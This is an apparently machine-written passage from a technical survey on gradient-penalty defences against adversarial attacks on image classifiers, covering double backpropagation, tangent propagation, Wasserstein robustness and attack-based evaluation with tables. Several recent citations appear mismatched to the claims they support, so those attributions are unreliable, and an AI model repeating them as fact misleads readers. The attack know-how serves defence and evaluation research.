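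*SOAR* (Ma, Faghri and colleagues, 2020) gives an example where the first-order penalty fails to remove a vulnerability. The data and the target vary only along the first of d input coordinates. Gradient descent finds the right first weight but leaves the others at their random starting values, because they have no effect on clean data. The model then has zero loss on all clean data, but an attacker can still exploit the unused weights. With 1,000 unused inputs, an average weight of 0.01 in magnitude and ε = 0.1, the attack shifts the prediction by 1 and raises the loss from 0 to 0.5. The first-order penalty is zero at this solution and does not shrink the unused weights.

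Ma and colleagues add the ε² term to their regularizer, and the regularizer then matches their attack exactly on this model. With cross-entropy, the penalty is also very small when predictions are confident and correct, and a loss that is flat near the input guarantees little about the loss in the rest of the ball.

### Averaging clean and attacked losses

Goodfellow and colleagues trained on the average of the clean loss and the FGSM loss. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2019), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, worked out what this means for the penalty. To first order,

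½[L(θ, x, y) + L(θ, x + εu*, y)] = L(θ, x, y) + (ε/2)‖∇ₓL‖*

The clean half of the average contributes no penalty, which explains the factor ½. More generally, if the attacked loss has weight a and the clean loss has weight 1 − a, the penalty is aε‖∇ₓL‖*. To first order, training on an equal mix at ε is the same as training only on attacked inputs at ε/2. The two can differ at larger budgets, because the mix includes the loss at the full distance ε, where curvature has more effect.

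FGSM training on the mix therefore corresponds to an ℓ1 penalty on the input gradient, and training with ℓ2 attacks corresponds to an ℓ2 penalty, which Drucker and LeCun proposed in 1991 to improve generalization. Because of the factor ½, a penalty with weight ε is twice as strong as an equal mix with budget ε, which matters when comparing the two methods.

### Why larger images are easier to attack

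The first-order term also predicts how vulnerability depends on the number of input values d. Goodfellow and colleagues' linear argument implies that vulnerability grows in proportion to d if the average size of the weights stays fixed. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues point out that the average size shrinks as d grows, because standard initialization draws the weights into a unit with a variance inversely proportional to its number of inputs, which keeps signals from growing or fading from layer to layer. Typical weights then scale like 1/√d, so the worst-case change grows like d/√d = √d.

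For a linear unit with d inputs and normally distributed weights of variance 1/d, the worst perturbation at ε = 8/255 moves the output by about 1.4 when the input is a CIFAR-10 image (d = 3,072). The change grows to about 9.7 for a typical 224-by-224 colour photograph (d = 150,528).

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that the same growth holds for deep ReLU networks at initialization. The derivative of an output score with respect to one pixel is a sum over all paths from that pixel to the output, in which each active path contributes the product of its weights. The proof then follows the squares of these products:

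1. The weights have mean zero and are uncorrelated, so products from different paths cancel on average. The expected squared derivative is the sum of the expected squares, one per path.
2. A weight into a unit with k inputs has variance 2/k. The ReLU blocks the signal half of the time, so each unit along a path contributes a factor of 1/k.
3. The product of these factors is a probability. It is the chance that a walk which starts at the output, and moves back at each unit to one of its inputs at random, follows exactly this path. Every such walk ends at some pixel, so the probabilities over all paths and pixels add up to one.

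The squared ℓ2 norm of a score's input gradient is therefore one on average, regardless of the number of pixels d, the depth or the widths of the layers. If the derivatives are similar in size across pixels, each is typically about 1/√d. The gradient of the cross-entropy is a combination of the score gradients, with coefficients that depend only on the predicted probabilities, so it scales the same way. Its ℓ1 norm grows like √d, and so does the first-order increase in the loss from an ℓ∞ attack with fixed ε.

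Other norms give the same result if the budget allows the same change per pixel. An ℓ2 budget must then grow like √d. The ℓ2 norm of the gradient stays constant, so their product again grows like √d.

The proof assumes that the blocking of units is independent of the weights, which is only approximately true. The proof also doesn't cover networks with residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. The pattern doesn't hold for average pooling either, because its fixed weights of 1/k are smaller than random weights of size about 1/√k. Training changes the weights, so the theorem doesn't directly apply to trained networks, though Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found similar growth in experiments after ordinary training.

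### Random noise has only a second-order effect

Adding random noise to training inputs is a much older way to make a network less sensitive. Let ξ be noise with mean zero and variance σ² in each coordinate, independent across coordinates. Averaging the second-order Taylor expansion over the noise, as Jacobsen, Gegenfurtner and Arvanitidis (2025) do in *Staying on the Manifold*, gives

E[L(θ, x + ξ, y)] ≈ L(θ, x, y) + (σ²/2) tr H

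where tr H, the trace of the Hessian, is the sum of the second derivatives of the loss along each coordinate. The first-order term ∇ₓL·ξ averages to zero because the noise is as likely to point down the slope as up. An adversary always chooses the uphill direction, so its effect is of order ε, while the noise has an effect of order σ². Halving the size halves the first and quarters the second.

In the logistic example, H is 0.42. Noise with σ = 0.25 raises the average loss by about 0.013, whereas the worst perturbation of size 0.25 raises it by 0.074. The gap widens with the dimension d. For a logistic classifier whose initial weights have variance 1/d, the trace of H stays about constant as d grows, while the adversary's first-order term grows like √d.

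Bishop (1995) showed in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization* that noise also amounts to a penalty on first derivatives. For a network output f, a target t and the loss (f − t)²/2, the noise term is

(σ²/2)[‖∇ₓf‖² + (f − t) tr ∇ₓ²f]

The second part can be negative and is awkward to compute. (Bishop prints it with an extra factor of ½, which does not affect the argument.) At the minimum of the noisy loss, f is within order σ² of the average target for that input. The second part therefore contributes only at order σ⁴ after averaging over targets, and can be dropped. This leaves (σ²/2)‖∇ₓf‖², a form of Tikhonov regularization, which penalizes the squared size of a function's derivatives. The argument holds only if data are plentiful and the network is flexible enough to reach the average target.

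For cross-entropy with a single output probability f, the same reasoning gives the penalty (σ²/2)‖∇ₓf‖²/(f(1 − f)). Bishop's method penalizes the gradient of the network's output, which can be large even when the loss is zero, while the adversarial penalty uses the gradient of the loss, which under squared error vanishes when the residual is zero.

Lyu and colleagues argued that the second-order term of an ℓ2 attack resembles the noise penalty. Their derivation replaces the Hessian with the product of the input gradient and its transpose. In the logistic example, this replaces a curvature of 0.42 with 0.057, so the resemblance is poor where the model is confident and correct.

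### Moving the whole data distribution

So far every example has had its own ball. We can instead limit the adversary's average perturbation over the whole training set, which lets it move some examples further than others. The p-Wasserstein distance measures this average. It is the smallest possible value of (average of tᵖ)^(1/p), where t is how far each bit of probability moves when one distribution is rearranged into the other. The adversary may choose any distribution within distance r of the training data. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, describe training against such a set as implicit regularization, in contrast to adding an explicit penalty.

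Gao, Chen and Kleywegt (2017), in *Distributional Robustness and Regularization in Statistical Learning*, proved that the two are equivalent to first order. With labels held fixed, the worst-case average loss is

average of L + r · (average of ‖∇ₓL‖*^q)^(1/q) + o(r)

where 1/p + 1/q = 1 and o(r) is an error that shrinks faster than r. The penalty comes from dividing up the budget. Moving example i by a distance tᵢ gains about tᵢ times the dual norm of its gradient, and Hölder's inequality gives the largest average gain for a given budget.

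Suppose there are two examples with gradient norms 0.1 and 0.7, and r = 0.1.

- For p = ∞, each example can move by at most 0.1. The penalty is 0.1 times the average norm, or 0.04. This is ordinary adversarial training with ε = r.
- For p = 2, the best plan moves the first example by 0.02 and the second by 0.14. The penalty is 0.1 times the root mean square of the norms, or 0.05.
- For p = 1, if examples move whole and the loss is linear, the best plan moves only the second example, by 0.2. The penalty is 0.1 times the largest norm, or 0.07.

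The case p = 2 is closely related to the method of Sinha and colleagues, which subtracts γ times the squared distance from the loss that the attacker maximizes. Adding γ times the budget to the expected penalized loss and minimizing over γ ≥ 0 gives the exact worst-case loss over the Wasserstein ball.

Gao and colleagues' theorem for p > 1 needs several conditions:

- Moving the data by a distance t changes the gradient of the loss by at most a constant times t^κ, for some κ between 0 and 1. The constant may vary from point to point if its relevant moment is finite. A Lipschitz gradient has κ = 1.
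- The order p is at least κ + 1, so p must be at least 2 for a general loss with a Lipschitz gradient.
- The data can take any real values, which excludes the usual limits on pixels.
- The radius r shrinks to zero as the number of training examples grows.

The condition on p prevents the adversary from moving a tiny fraction of the data extremely far. If the loss grows quadratically, moving a fraction m by r/m^(1/p) uses the whole budget and gains an amount proportional to r²m^(1−2/p). For p below 2, this gain grows without limit as m shrinks. *Finite-Sample Guarantees for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2020) likewise links p = 2 to gradient regularization under a Lipschitz gradient, and p = 1 to Lipschitz regularization, which penalizes the loss's steepest slope anywhere.

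For a linear classifier with logistic loss and p = 1, the equivalence is exact at any radius. Gao and colleagues show that the worst-case average loss is the clean average plus r‖w‖*, an ordinary penalty on the weights. In the logistic example with r = 0.25, this gives 0.1269 + 0.25 × 2 = 0.6269. That is about three times the robust loss of 0.2014 when each example can move by at most 0.25. The adversary approaches 0.6269 by moving a shrinking share of the data further past the decision boundary, where the slope of the loss is close to 2 instead of 0.24.

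## Training on input derivatives: double backpropagation and tangent propagation

The gradient penalty contains the derivative of the loss with respect to the input, so gradient descent on the penalty has to differentiate that derivative with respect to the weights. The formula ε(∇θ∇ₓL)u* from the previous section contains a matrix of mixed second derivatives, with about 31 billion entries for a network with ten million weights and CIFAR-10 images. Double backpropagation computes the product of this matrix and u* without forming the matrix, using about twice the computation of ordinary training.

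### Double backpropagation by hand

The algorithm has four steps:

1. Run the network forward to get the loss.
2. Backpropagate from the loss to the input, which gives ∇ₓL.
3. Compute the penalty from ∇ₓL, for example half its squared ℓ2 norm.
4. Backpropagate from the penalty to the weights. This pass goes back through steps 2 and 1, because the weights affect both.

Take a network with one input and one hidden unit, f = a·tanh(wx), and the squared error ½(f − t)². Let w = 0.5, a = 2, x = 1 and the target t = 0.5. The forward pass gives the hidden unit h = tanh(0.5) = 0.462, the output f = 0.924, the residual r = f − t = 0.424 and the loss 0.090.

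The backward pass multiplies the residual by the derivative of each operation on the way to the input. The slope of tanh at the hidden unit is s = 1 − h² = 0.786, so the input gradient is

g = r · a · s · w = 0.334

and the penalty ½g² is 0.056. The second backward pass needs the derivative of g with respect to each weight. The weight w affects g in three ways:

- It is a factor of g, which contributes r·a·s = 0.667.
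- It changes the output and therefore r, which contributes (a·s·w)(a·s·x) = 1.237.
- It changes the slope s, because tanh flattens as its input grows. This contributes (r·a·w)(−2h·s·x) = −0.308.

The sum is 1.596, and multiplying by g gives 0.532, the derivative of the penalty with respect to w. The same calculation for a gives 0.177. With penalty weight λ, training adds λ(0.532, 0.177) to the clean loss's gradient of (0.667, 0.196).

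### Passes and memory

In *A Closer Look at Double Backpropagation*, Etmann (2019) counted how often each method applies a layer's linear map, such as a convolution, or its transpose. The table gives these counts for a network with L layers and C outputs, and adds seven-step PGD training, counted the same way.

| Training loss | Linear operations | 20 layers, 10 outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Clean loss | 2L − 1 | 39 |
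| Clean loss plus loss-gradient penalty | 4L − 1 | 79 |
| Clean loss plus penalty on one output's gradient | 5L − 2 | 98 |
| Loss under seven-step PGD | 16L − 1 | 319 |
| Clean loss plus penalty on all outputs' gradients | 2L − 1 + C(3L − 1) | 629 |

A penalty on the loss gradient takes less computation than a penalty on one output's gradient because ordinary training already computes most of the first backward pass. The counts exclude the products that form the weight gradients. Including them gives totals of 3L − 1 for the clean loss and 6L − 1 with the loss-gradient penalty, so the ratio is still about two.

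Memory use also roughly doubles. Ordinary backpropagation stores the activations of every layer until the backward pass has used them. Double backpropagation must also store the intermediate results of the first backward pass, as if the network were twice as deep.

### The finite-difference shortcut

Let d be the input gradient divided by its ℓ2 norm. Danskin's theorem allows us to hold d fixed when we differentiate the norm, so

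∇θ‖∇ₓL‖₂ = (∇θ∇ₓL)d = lim [∇θL(θ, x + hd, y) − ∇θL(θ, x, y)]/h as h → 0

The right side is the rate at which the ordinary weight gradient changes when the input moves along d. Flake and Pearlmutter's *Differentiating Functions of the Jacobian with Respect to the Weights* presents J-prop, an algorithm that computes rates of this kind exactly. J-prop stores each variable in backpropagation together with that variable's rate of change along the chosen input direction. It takes a constant multiple of the computation needed for an ordinary gradient.

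Finlay and Oberman (2019), in *Scaleable Input Gradient Regularization for Adversarial Robustness*, avoid second derivatives altogether by keeping h small but finite:

‖∇ₓL‖₂² ≈ ([L(θ, x + hd, y) − L(θ, x, y)]/h)²

Their method computes d with one backward pass and then treats it as a constant. It evaluates the loss at x and x + hd, and backpropagates from the squared difference to the weights in the usual way. In the worked example with h = 0.01, the estimate of the input gradient is 0.336 instead of 0.334, and the penalty's derivative in w is 0.536 instead of 0.532.

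The error in the estimated norm is at most βh/2, where β bounds the curvature, so h should be small. But if h is too small, the two losses agree in most of their digits, and rounding errors dominate the difference. Finlay and Oberman used h = 0.01.

Applied to the plain norm with weight ε, the shortcut gives the training loss

L(θ, x, y) + (ε/h)[L(θ, x + hd, y) − L(θ, x, y)]

With h = ε the clean loss cancels, leaving L(θ, x + εd, y), the loss under a one-step ℓ2 attack. With a much smaller h, the finite difference depends almost only on the slope at x, while with h = ε it also depends on the curvature between x and the edge of the ball. Finlay and Oberman consider the finite difference's error an advantage because training on the finite difference also discourages upward curvature, though only along d and within distance h.

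On CIFAR-10 networks, they found the shortcut roughly 50% faster than double backpropagation, and on smaller MNIST networks about 10% faster. Both methods take 4L − 1 linear operations, since the shortcut needs a forward and a backward pass at each of two inputs, so the gain probably comes from memory use and from software that handles ordinary passes more efficiently. Their CIFAR-10 network took 2.1 hours to train without a defence, 5.2 hours with the penalty and 12.1 hours with seven-step PGD at ε = 8/255. On ImageNet-1k, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the penalty raised training time from 20 hours to about 33 on four consumer graphics cards.

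### Choosing the norm

The plain norm ‖∇ₓL‖ matches the first-order worst-case loss for a fixed budget, but it has a kink at zero. Its derivative keeps the same magnitude however small the input gradient is, and reverses direction when the gradient passes through zero. Training with a fixed step size can therefore overshoot repeatedly. At zero the direction d is undefined, so implementations have to set it to some value, usually zero.

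The squared norm is smooth at zero. The weight gradient of (λ/2)‖∇ₓL‖² is λ‖∇ₓL‖ times the weight gradient of the plain norm, so the squared penalty acts like a penalty on the plain norm with budget λ‖∇ₓL‖. With λ = 0.1, an example whose gradient norm is 2 gets a budget of 0.2, and one whose norm is 0.1 gets 0.01.

This is the penalty for an attacker who pays for the size of the perturbation, as in the method of Sinha and colleagues. Finlay and Oberman derive the bound, which in the notation used earlier is

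φ_γ(θ) ≤ L + ‖∇ₓL‖*²/(2(γ − β)) for γ > β

In the logistic example with γ = 2 and β = 1, the bound is 0.155, compared with the true value of 0.145.

The penalty uses the dual of the norm that bounds the attack, so the attack determines whether the penalty is ℓ1 or ℓ2. An ℓ1 penalty is harder to train on because it has a kink wherever any coordinate of the input gradient is zero. Squaring the ℓ1 norm doesn't remove the kink if another coordinate is nonzero.

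For the squared ℓ1 penalty, Finlay and Oberman replace d with the signs of the input gradient divided by √N, where N is the number of input values. The finite difference then estimates ‖∇ₓL‖₁/√N, so its square estimates ‖∇ₓL‖₁²/N. On CIFAR-10, where N is 3,072, a weight of 1 on the squared estimate is equivalent to a weight of 1/3,072 on the squared ℓ1 norm, so a value of λ published for one penalty can't be used unchanged for the other.

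### Loss gradient or Jacobian

The Jacobian J is the matrix of derivatives of every output with respect to every input. The chain rule gives ∇ₓL = Jᵀv, where v is the derivative of the loss with respect to the outputs. For cross-entropy on a classifier's output scores, v is the vector of predicted probabilities minus a vector with 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere. On confident, correct predictions v is close to zero, so the loss-gradient penalty nearly vanishes there even if J is large.

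*L1-norm double backpropagation adversarial defense* (Seck, Loosli and Canu, 2019) therefore penalizes the ℓ1 norm of every output's input gradient. A more common choice is the squared Frobenius norm, the sum of the squares of all entries of J. Both penalties still affect well-classified examples, but they also restrict changes that an attacker could not exploit, such as a rise in the correct class's score.

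Penalties on the full Jacobian J need one double backpropagation per output, which for ten classes takes more computation than seven-step PGD. For ReLU networks, Etmann merges the last passes of the computations for all C outputs into one. With 20 layers and ten outputs, this reduces the number of operations for the penalty alone from 610 to 439. A random estimate takes even less computation, with one double backpropagation per update. If v is a random unit vector with C entries, the average of ‖Jᵀv‖² is the squared Frobenius norm of J divided by C, so ‖Jᵀv‖² multiplied by C is an unbiased estimate of the squared norm.

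The vector v has to be random. To save time in their experiments with adversarial training, Seck and colleagues added up the derivatives of all outputs before taking absolute values, which is the same as setting every entry of v to 1. If the outputs are probabilities, their derivatives always add up to zero because the probabilities add up to one. If the outputs are raw scores, the sum of derivatives measures only how far all scores rise together, which doesn't change the classification. We can therefore learn little about Jacobian penalties from those experiments.

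### Setting the penalty weight

For a plain dual-norm penalty on the loss gradient, the natural weight is the attack budget ε. Squared and Jacobian penalties have no such rule, so practitioners search for a value. Seck and colleagues tried weights from 0.1 to 50 on three MNIST networks without adversarial training. For one network, accuracy under FGSM at ε = 0.3 rose from 22.6% at the smallest weight to 46.0% at a weight of 10, and was no better at 50. For another, it rose only from 3.2% to 6.4% over the whole range. Clean accuracy barely changed, so it could not be used to choose the best weight.

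### Why ReLU makes the penalty hard to train

In the worked example, w also changed the slope of the hidden unit, which contributed −0.308. With a ReLU unit, this contribution disappears because the slope is either 0 or 1, so its derivative is zero wherever it exists. But the slope still jumps when the unit's input crosses zero. The penalty then jumps too, and the gradient on either side does not reflect this.

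Suppose f = 2·ReLU(x + b) and the penalty is the square of the output's derivative with respect to x at x = 1. The penalty is 4 for every b above −1 and 0 for every b below. Its derivative with respect to b is zero on both sides, so gradient descent on the penalty never changes b, even when a tiny change would remove the penalty. Etmann shows more generally that when a penalty is applied to the derivatives of a ReLU network's raw output scores, its gradient with respect to every bias is zero. A penalty on the loss gradient can have a nonzero gradient with respect to the biases, because v also depends on them.

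The penalty can also be zero near a kink. With b = −1.05, the unit is inactive at x = 1 and the penalty is zero, but increasing x by 0.1 activates the unit and raises the output by 0.1. Finlay and Oberman give this as a reason why small gradients in ReLU networks do not guarantee small changes nearby. Their finite difference would not detect the kink either, because d is zero when the gradient is zero.

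Etmann argues that the jumps are a smaller problem in practice. The penalty still varies with the weights that multiply the inputs, so training can lower it. Averaging over a batch also makes each jump smaller, although it adds places where a jump can occur. With 100 examples, a jump of 4 for one example changes the average by 0.04. Averaging doesn't restore the missing contribution, because the gradient for each example still lacks it.

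Smooth activation functions restore the effect of each weight on the slopes of the hidden units. One example is softplus, log(1 + exp(kz))/k, whose slope rises from 0 to 1 over a range of z proportional to 1/k and whose second derivative is at most k/4. For moderate k, the second backward pass includes this effect. As k grows, softplus approaches ReLU, and the effect becomes zero almost everywhere and very large in a narrow band around z = 0. Smooth activations also have the continuous second derivatives that the earlier formula for the penalty's gradient assumes.

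### Double backpropagation began as a way to generalize

Double backpropagation predates its use against adversarial attacks by more than twenty years. Drucker and Le Cun (1991) introduced it in *Improving generalization performance in character recognition* to make networks more accurate on characters outside the training set. They reasoned that a small change in the input should cause little change in the output, so they added a function of the Jacobian to the usual training error, and they reported better generalization. The formulas in their journal paper the following year cover networks with one hidden layer, and Etmann later extended them to general architectures.

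According to Seck and colleagues, Drucker and Le Cun noted that a penalty on the loss gradient becomes small on well-classified examples, and that its weight must therefore be large.

Weight decay, which penalizes the squared size of the weights, was the established alternative. For a model whose output is linear in its inputs, this is the same as penalizing the output's derivative, because the derivative is the weight vector. Flake and Pearlmutter point out that the equivalence fails for nonlinear networks. In the worked example, raising w from 0.5 to 5 multiplies the weight decay penalty on w by a hundred, but the larger weight saturates the tanh unit and reduces the output's derivative from 0.786 to 0.002.

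### Tangent propagation

At about the same time, Simard, Victorri and colleagues, in *Tangent Prop*, used derivatives to teach a network about specific transformations. A slightly rotated 3 is still a 3, so a small rotation should not change the network's output. Let s(α, x) be the image x rotated by angle α, with s(0, x) = x. The tangent vector t is the derivative of s with respect to α at α = 0. To compute t for a 16-by-16 image, they rotated the image by a tiny angle, smoothed it, subtracted the original and divided by the angle.

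The chain rule says that the output f changes at rate Jt as the image begins to rotate. With one tangent vector tᵢ per transformation, the training objective is

E + μ Σ ‖J(x)tᵢ − kᵢ‖²

where E is the usual training error, the sum runs over training examples and transformations, and kᵢ is the desired rate of change. For invariance kᵢ is zero. The method can also train towards other known derivatives.

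A forward pass through a linearized copy of the network computes Jt for all outputs at once. Each layer multiplies the incoming tangent vector by its weights and by the slopes of its units. A backward pass then gives the weight gradient, so each tangent vector takes one extra forward and one extra backward pass, regardless of the number of classes.

Simard and colleagues tested tangent propagation on 480 handwritten digits, 160 of which formed the test set. They trained a small convolutional network on 10 to 320 of the others, using tangent vectors for horizontal and vertical shifts. In their plotted curves, tangent propagation had lower test error than plain backpropagation. The problem was easy because the digits were linearly separable, and this comparison did not include training on shifted copies.

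A second experiment did compare tangent propagation with added training data. Two networks learned to fit a function of one variable with three flat stretches. One trained on nine points spread over the stretches, and the other on three points with a penalty on the derivative at each. Tangent propagation reached stable performance after 1,300 passes through its data, compared with 8,000 for the nine-point network. Each pass was also shorter, with six forward propagations instead of nine, so training was about nine times faster overall. The paper attributes the difference to the strong correlation between neighbouring points, which slows gradient descent.

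In a later chapter, *Transformation Invariance in Pattern Recognition* (1998), Simard, Le Cun and colleagues acknowledge that "not many experiments have been done" with the method. They advise using a large network, because a small one may not be able to fit the training data while satisfying the strong constraint of invariance. They also recommend alternating ordinary updates with updates for one tangent vector at a time, which converges faster than grouping all the tangent vectors.

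### Protecting chosen directions or all of them

Tangent propagation and the worst-case penalty are first-order approximations for different sets of allowed perturbations. If the attacker may only add αt to the image, with α between −ε and ε, the set S is a line segment. To first order, the worst-case loss is then

L + ε|t·∇ₓL|

This is tangent propagation applied to the loss, with an absolute value in place of the square. For an ℓ2 ball, the penalty is ε‖∇ₓL‖₂, which penalizes the loss's sensitivity in every direction. Suppose the input gradient is (3, −4) and the tangent vector is (0.8, 0.6). Their inner product is zero, so tangent propagation adds no penalty, but an ℓ2 attack can still raise the loss at a rate of 5 per unit distance by moving along the gradient.

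For real images, Simard and colleagues used up to six tangent vectors, which cover shifts, rotations, expansions and other linear distortions. Penalizing all six also covers their combinations, because the derivative along a sum of tangent vectors is the sum of the derivatives. But a 16-by-16 image has 256 dimensions, so the penalty leaves at least 250 unconstrained, and an attacker who can change pixels independently can use all of them.

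An ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.1 excludes even a one-pixel shift of a black-and-white digit, which changes the values along the digit's edges by up to 1. Tangent propagation targets such changes, but its penalty constrains only the derivative at the original image. This local constraint is partly desirable, because a 6 rotated far enough becomes a 9.

### Contractive autoencoders and Jacobian regularization

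An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input into a code and reconstructs the input from that code. *Learning invariant features through local space contraction* (Rifai, Muller and colleagues, 2011) added the Frobenius norm of the encoder's Jacobian to the reconstruction error. The penalty makes the code insensitive to small input changes, while the reconstruction error prevents the code from becoming constant. The resulting contractive autoencoder matched or outperformed other regularized autoencoders, including those trained to remove noise, on a range of datasets.

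For an encoder with a single layer of logistic units, the squared Frobenius norm has a simple formula:

‖J‖²_F = Σⱼ [hⱼ(1 − hⱼ)]² ‖wⱼ‖₂²

where hⱼ is the value of code unit j and wⱼ is its weight vector. The forward pass already provides everything in the formula, so training needs only ordinary backpropagation.

Later work applied the same norm to the outputs of deep classifiers, which again requires double backpropagation. Etmann cites one such method, published in 2017 by Sokolić and colleagues, which aims to enlarge the classifier's margin, the distance from an input to the nearest decision boundary. When the Jacobian is small, the scores change slowly, so the input must move farther before another class's score exceeds the correct one's. Penalizing the Jacobian only at the training inputs does not bound that distance, because the Jacobian may grow between the input and the boundary.

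## Testing penalty-trained models against attacks

A gradient penalty flattens the loss at the training images, but an attacker can choose any point in the ball around each image. Only attacking the trained model shows how much robustness the penalty provides. On ImageNet, a penalty-trained model has come within five points of an adversarially trained one with about 63% of the computation. Many earlier results are harder to trust, because small input gradients can make an attack fail even when the model is not robust.

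### Gradient masking and how to detect it

FGSM and PGD can miss a damaging perturbation if the input gradient is close to zero or points the wrong way, a problem called gradient masking. Many published defences relied on gradient masking until stronger attacks broke them, as *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (2026) recounts. Gradient penalties may well cause it too, since they shrink the input gradient that these attacks use.

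Finlay and Oberman give a condition that separates real robustness from masking. Let ℓ be the highest score of any wrong class minus the score of the correct class, so that ℓ is negative when the classification is correct. Let ω(ε) be the most by which the first-order approximation underestimates ℓ over perturbations of size ε. No such perturbation can change the classification if

−ℓ(x) > ε‖∇ₓℓ(x)‖* + ω(ε)

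A small gradient is therefore not enough, since the margin −ℓ(x) may have shrunk too. Suppose the margin is 2, the gradient norm is 10 and ω is negligible, so the image is safe up to ε = 0.2. Dividing all output scores by ten reduces the margin to 0.2 and the gradient norm to 1, so the image is still safe only up to ε = 0.2. The error ω(ε) may also be large, as it is when a ReLU unit that is inactive at the image switches on nearby.

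In practice, ω has to be estimated from samples, and the estimates can be too low. For one penalty-trained CIFAR-10 network, Finlay and Oberman's estimate implied an error rate of at most 55.3% at 8/255, but their attacks reached 58.7%. The condition explains masking well, but it is not a guarantee when ω is estimated.

The usual checks compare attacks whose results should come out in a known order:

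- A gradient-free attack should do no better than a good gradient attack. Square Attack, which *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (2026) uses for this purpose, changes randomly chosen square regions of the image. If it succeeds where PGD fails, the gradients are misleading.
- A transfer attack computes perturbations on another model and applies them to the target. It should be weaker than an attack on the target itself.
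- A larger budget should eventually bring accuracy down to chance. At an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5, an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey, so a model that still scores well has defeated the attack, not the attacker.
- More steps should make little difference once the attack has converged.

A checklist by Carlini and colleagues, summarized in *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), also includes attacks adapted to the particular defence. Passing all these checks makes masking unlikely but doesn't rule it out. The choice of attack can matter more than the choice of training method. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), a CIFAR-10 network trained with a variant of FGSM scored 51.3% under 50-step PGD and 42.4% under AutoAttack.

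### The first tests used weak attacks

In *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017) tested double backpropagation as a defence, to their knowledge for the first time. They trained a small convolutional network on three sets of small images: MNIST, notMNIST (letters in many typefaces) and SVHN (house numbers from street photographs). They compared double backpropagation, which penalises the squared ℓ2 norm of the input gradient, with FGSM training at ε = 0.3 and with defensive distillation. They computed FGSM perturbations on each network and applied them to all the others.

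The penalty-trained networks withstood perturbations computed on other networks well. FGSM training was sometimes slightly better up to ε = 0.3, the budget used in that training, and the penalty was generally better above it. But perturbations computed on a penalty-trained network fooled that network as well as the others. This much less favourable result is the relevant one for the robust loss, which assumes an attacker who knows the weights. Ross and Doshi-Velez also chose the penalty weight by accuracy against transferred FGSM examples, the test on which the method did well. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) notes that FGSM underestimates worst-case vulnerability.

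In the same experiment, defensive distillation was a clear case of masking. This method trains a network twice, the second time on the first network's output probabilities. It divides the output scores by a constant, here 50, during training but not at test time. The test-time scores are then so large that the input gradient rounds to zero. On MNIST and notMNIST, most FGSM perturbations computed from the distilled networks left the input unchanged, so the networks looked robust. But perturbations computed from any other network fooled them at least as easily as they fooled an undefended network.

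### Near agreement at small budgets

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested the first-order theory more directly by checking whether training with penalties and training on attacks produce the same networks. They trained many copies of one convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with ℓ1 or ℓ2 gradient penalties, one-step attacks in ℓ∞ or ℓ2, or seven-step PGD, varying the strength of each. After they rescaled the strengths to make the norms comparable, the curves for the methods nearly coincided. At a given clean accuracy, each method left about the same share of images vulnerable. That share depended almost entirely on the average size of the input gradient, whichever method had reduced it.

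This is good evidence for the expansion, and it came from networks with ReLU units and batch normalization. However, the test attacks had an ℓ∞ budget of only 0.5% of the pixel range, or about 1.3/255, which is a sixth of the usual CIFAR-10 budget. The error from curvature grows roughly with the square of the budget.

The same work found that during training, gradient norms fell on the training images but rose on the test images. A low penalty at the end of training is therefore weak evidence that the loss is flat around new images.

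### CIFAR-10 at the usual budget

Finlay and Oberman compared models trained with squared ℓ1 penalties, computed by finite differences, to models trained with seven-step PGD at 8/255. They attacked 1,000 images with PGD and three other methods, including the gradient-free Boundary attack, and kept the smallest successful perturbation for each image. PGD found the smallest perturbation for most images, but one of the other attacks found it for a significant portion. The table converts their error rates into accuracies.

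| Training | Clean | 2/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.6% | 29.2% | 1.1% |
| PGD at 2/255 | 93.8% | 83.2% | 46.1% |
| PGD at 8/255 | 83.7% | 77.1% | 54.0% |
| Penalty, weight 0.1 | 93.6% | 75.1% | 29.6% |
| Penalty, weight 1 | 91.0% | 81.5% | 41.3% |

They conclude that adversarial training is better by about five points but takes more than twice as long. The five-point gap is between the stronger penalty and the network trained at 2/255, with both tested at 8/255. In the same test, the penalty is 12.7 points behind the network trained at 8/255, though it is 7.3 points ahead of that network on clean images and 4.4 points ahead at 2/255. So the penalty was competitive for small perturbations and clearly worse for large ones.

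The ℓ2 results overstate the penalty's advantage over PGD training, because the penalty was designed for ℓ2 while PGD training used ℓ∞ attacks. The average ℓ2 distance to the nearest adversarial image was 0.81 with the stronger penalty and 0.74 with PGD training at 8/255.

On ImageNet, a ResNet-50 trained with the ℓ2 penalty had the correct class among its top five predictions for 47% of images at an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255, compared with 10% for an undefended network. At 8/255, the penalty-trained network's rate fell to 4%. There was no adversarially trained ImageNet model for comparison, because training one would have taken too long.

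### A Swin Transformer on ImageNet

Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, made that comparison. They used the base-sized Swin Transformer, an image classifier with smooth activation functions instead of ReLU. Starting from a pretrained model, they trained for 100 epochs on clean images only, with the loss

0.8 L + 1.2 ε‖∇ₓL‖₁

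where ε = 4/255. Relative to the clean loss, the penalty is 1.5 times as strong as the first-order expansion prescribes. The adversarially trained model also started from a pretrained model and used three-step PGD at 4/255, with a training recipe that was then the state of the art. The last three columns give accuracy under AutoAttack.

| Training | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
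| Ordinary | 84.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Gradient penalty | 77.8% | 72.0% | 66.2% | 51.6% |
| PGD, 3 steps | 77.2% | 72.5% | 67.4% | 56.1% |

Penalty training is 4.5 points behind adversarial training at a budget of 4/255, 1.2 points at 2/255 and 0.4 points at 1/255. The last two gaps may understate the difference, since adversarial training at those smaller budgets might have done better. Under a 100-step PGD attack with budgets up to 32/255, the gap grew but stayed below ten points.

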